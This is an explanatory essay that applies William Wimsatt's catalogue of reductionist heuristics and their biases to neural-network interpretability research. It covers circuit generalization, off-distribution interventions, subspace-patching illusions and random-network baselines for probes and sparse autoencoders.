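Researchers usually find out which parts of a system matter by taking it apart, and this method produces characteristic errors. William Wimsatt first described them in 1980, in an essay on evolutionary biology. His *Reductionism and its heuristics* (2006) lists 20 of them. He calls reductionist strategies *heuristics* because they save effort but can give a wrong answer even when applied correctly to true information.

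### Why reductionists simplify the environment first

Wimsatt traces the errors to the way reductionists set up a problem:

1. A researcher chooses a system to study, which divides the world into the system and its environment.
2. Both are too complex to study in full, so the researcher has to simplify.
3. A reductionist wants to explain the system by its parts, and therefore simplifies the environment first and more severely.

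Step 3 is hard to avoid. Someone who treated the system as uniform and constant would have no parts left to study, whereas treating the environment that way leaves plenty to do. Three of the resulting biases are especially relevant to neural networks:

- *Simplifying the context.* An experimenter who holds the environment constant will see no effect of the environment, because the experiment could not have revealed one.
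- *Localizing a relation in a part.* An engine sputters if someone removes a spark plug, but it would be a mistake to conclude that spark plugs are "sputter suppressors".
- *Testing locally.* Researchers test a model only under conditions like those in which they built it, such as a laboratory.

The choice of what to study can also bias what is found. Mendel kept 7 of the 22 pea traits he considered, choosing ones that were fairly constant. Wimsatt suspects that this excluded traits subject to epistasis, which would have varied with the plants' other genes. If so, the choice made Mendel's laws easier to find but also made them look more general than they are.

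### Group selection

Wimsatt's main example was the debate over units of selection, or whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. Biologists in this debate often describe fitness as a property of a gene, though it also depends on the environment. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, so the allele can help people in regions where malaria is present but not where it is absent.

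He also examined mathematical models of group selection. Altruists, who help others in ways that reduce their own chances of surviving and reproducing, tend to become rarer within a group, but groups with more altruists may do better than other groups. Selection between groups therefore requires the groups to differ. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade showed that the standard models made assumptions unfavorable to group selection. One was the *migrant pool*, in which migrants from all groups mix and the founders of each new group come at random from the mixture.

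A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose that half of the groups contain 80% altruists, the other half contain 20%, and each new group has 10 founders. The variance in the share of altruists among the new groups is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10} = 0.025$$

if the founders come from a common pool, and

$$0.3^2 + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10} = 0.106$$

if all the founders of a new group come from the same old one. The pool removes over three quarters of the variation that group selection needs. Wimsatt says that simplifying the environment in this way "often legislates higher-level systems out of existence".

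This is a good criticism of the models, but it doesn't show that group selection is common. In some species, migrants may mix. Biased models also weren't the only source of disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, people in the debate were asking four different questions about what a unit of selection is.

### Independent methods and neighboring levels

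Wimsatt recommends checking a result by methods that do not share the same errors, as geneticists can when they map genes. The distance between two genes on a linkage map depends partly on the temperature at which the gametes formed and on how well the different kinds of offspring survive. Geneticists can also locate a gene by finding which chromosome deletions remove it. Unlike linkage mapping, this method does not count recombinations, so the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

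He also recommends modeling a process at one level, then one level up and one level down, to see whether the assumptions still make sense. Someone modeling group selection might track where individual founders come from before assuming they are drawn from a common pool. A similar check is to redraw the system's boundary and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### Narrow sets of prompts

Wimsatt was writing about biology, so applying his list to neural networks is an extrapolation. A network component's environment consists of the other components and the text the network processes.

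Researchers often look for a circuit using prompts that follow a single template, such as the sentences about Mary and John. Suppose a proposed circuit gives the right prediction on all 100 test prompts. If it failed on 3% of such prompts, it would pass all 100 tests only about 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$. So its failure rate is probably below 3%, but this conclusion applies only to prompts from that template.

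*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical review with some experiments of its own, reports that circuits often fail to generalize and vary with minor experimental choices. The components DeepMind found in Chinchilla fit this pattern, as they did less well when the format of the task changed. Gao and colleagues chose simple tasks, much as Mendel chose constant traits. This was a sensible way to start, but success on simple tasks is weak evidence about harder ones.

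### Interventions outside the normal range

Wimsatt also warns against ignoring the damage an experiment does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those the network normally has. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The paper distinguishes harmless departures from "pernicious" ones, which can mislead researchers about how the network works.

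Even an ordinary value can be abnormal in combination with others. A standard measure of this is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)},$$

where $a$ is the activation vector, $\mu$ is its average, and $\Sigma$ records how much the entries vary and how closely they vary together. Suppose that two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are at 1, $D$ is 1.03. If a researcher ablates the first by setting it to its average, $D$ rises to 2.29. Zero is a perfectly normal value for that neuron, but not when the other one is at 1.

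*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags any patch whose distance $D$ is above 2. It classifies the departure as harmless if the patch has less than a tenth of the effect that researchers are trying to explain, and as pernicious otherwise. The warning is useful, but the test is crude. For a bell-shaped distribution over $n$ numbers, a typical activation has a distance of about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 for 100 numbers, so a fixed threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything. A large effect may also be genuine even when the activation is unusual.

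### A direction that opens an unused pathway

Researchers can also patch a single direction in activation space and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ gives

$$x' = x_B + \big[(x_A - x_B)\cdot v\big]\,v .$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that this can produce. In a minimal example, an activation consists of two numbers:

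- The first is 1 on prompt $A$ and −1 on prompt $B$, but later layers ignore it.
- The second is 0 on both prompts. Later layers would change the answer if it became positive, but it never does on these prompts.

Now let $v$ point halfway between the two, so $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching along $v$ changes the activation on prompt $B$ from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and the answer changes. This happens because the patch uses a difference that doesn't affect the network's output to activate a pathway that is normally inactive. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network uses $v$ to distinguish the prompts, when whatever makes the answers differ must be somewhere else.

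This is a localization error in Wimsatt's sense. Patching the whole activation would expose it, because that gives $(1, 0)$, which has no effect on the answer. The check is less conclusive in a real network, where the rest of the activation may carry useful information. The illusion can also occur when researchers patch several directions together.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance, found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability also produces false positives, and looks for them in networks with random weights.

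In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes on the language model BERT to tell whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They used 1,000 sentences and repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. If $k$ of $B$ random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

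With 100 random networks, for example, $p$ is 0.01 if none of them does as well and 0.08 if seven do. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the probes on the random networks.

A third experiment tested whether a 160-million-parameter Pythia model represents where places are. Here the random versions kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. After random layers this fell to about 38%, while the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore contribute something, but much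 of the location information the probes found was already in the embeddings, which a comparison with guessing alone would not have shown.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made random versions that kept the average and spread of each set of weights. They trained autoencoders on both kinds of model and sampled 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote a description of each entry and then used it to judge which tokens activated the entry.

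In the largest model, descriptions of the trained and random versions scored about equally well. Scores were near chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The method can distinguish trained from random models in some cases. Random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored relatively low, and earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of models trained on chess had found clear differences.

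Entries from random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. One possible explanation is that text is sparse, meaning that any given word is rare, and a random network preserves this sparsity. If so, an entry that responds to a single word is easy to describe but reveals little about what the network learned. In Wimsatt's terms, researchers would be attributing a property of the network's environment to the network itself.

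Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to their random starting points, and trained the rest. On activations from language models, these baselines did nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
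|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single entries matching known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's behavior | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines differed in how random they were. In one, each direction could turn by up to about 37° from its starting point, which leaves some room for learning. Trained autoencoders may still find something real, but the results show that good scores on these tests are not enough to establish that they do.

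### The case for decomposing first

Because a heuristic's errors are systematic, someone who understands how it works can predict where it will fail, and perhaps correct it. Wimsatt therefore did not conclude that researchers should stop taking systems apart.

Critics of Thomas Hunt Morgan's school, such as William Bateson and Richard Goldschmidt, wanted a theory of heredity that also explained how traits develop. Morgan's students set development aside. Hermann Muller defended this choice in 1922, arguing that mutations with very different effects on the body pass equally reliably to offspring, so how a gene is inherited must be separate from how it acts. The narrower problem of inheritance turned out to be solvable. But according to William Wimsatt, this approach also split the study of heredity from the study of development, and biologists began to reconnect them only decades later.

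Interpretability researchers can make the same defense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses, not test them. A sparse autoencoder can be a good source of hypotheses even if many of its dictionary entries turn out to be useless.

Methods with the same bias will agree with each other, so comparing them does not reveal the error. Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times more common than others. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. A researcher who compared these three without knowing the true features might have taken their agreement as independent support for the results. The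 bias is predictable, since common features contribute most to the reconstruction error, but researchers still have to look for the rare features by other means.

### Controls now in use

Random baselines are the most direct control, and the right one depends on the claim. Randomizing the whole network tests whether a result depends on training. Randomizing the layers but keeping the embeddings tests what the layers add, and shuffling the labels tests whether a probe would find a pattern even in arbitrary labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of these tests need no retraining, and that 20 random versions are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level. Even when a probe passes these tests, researchers need to intervene on the model to show that it uses the information the probe found.

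Held-out inputs guard against local testing only if they differ from the original ones in a way that could expose a mistake. For the sentence about Mary and John, changing the structure tests a circuit better than changing only the names, which is a weak test. Gao and colleagues did better still by using their bracket-counting circuit to predict that the model would misjudge long lists. This resembles Wimsatt's advice to work at several levels, because they used an account of the parts to make a new prediction about the behavior of the whole.

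Researchers can also test a method on a network they already understand. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such "model organisms", borrowing the biologists' term for species like the fruit fly. Wimsatt, however, lists testing only on specially engineered model organisms as a source of bias, and the results from the artificial activations illustrate the problem. One kind of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features when all were equally common, but 43% when their frequencies varied, as they do in real text.
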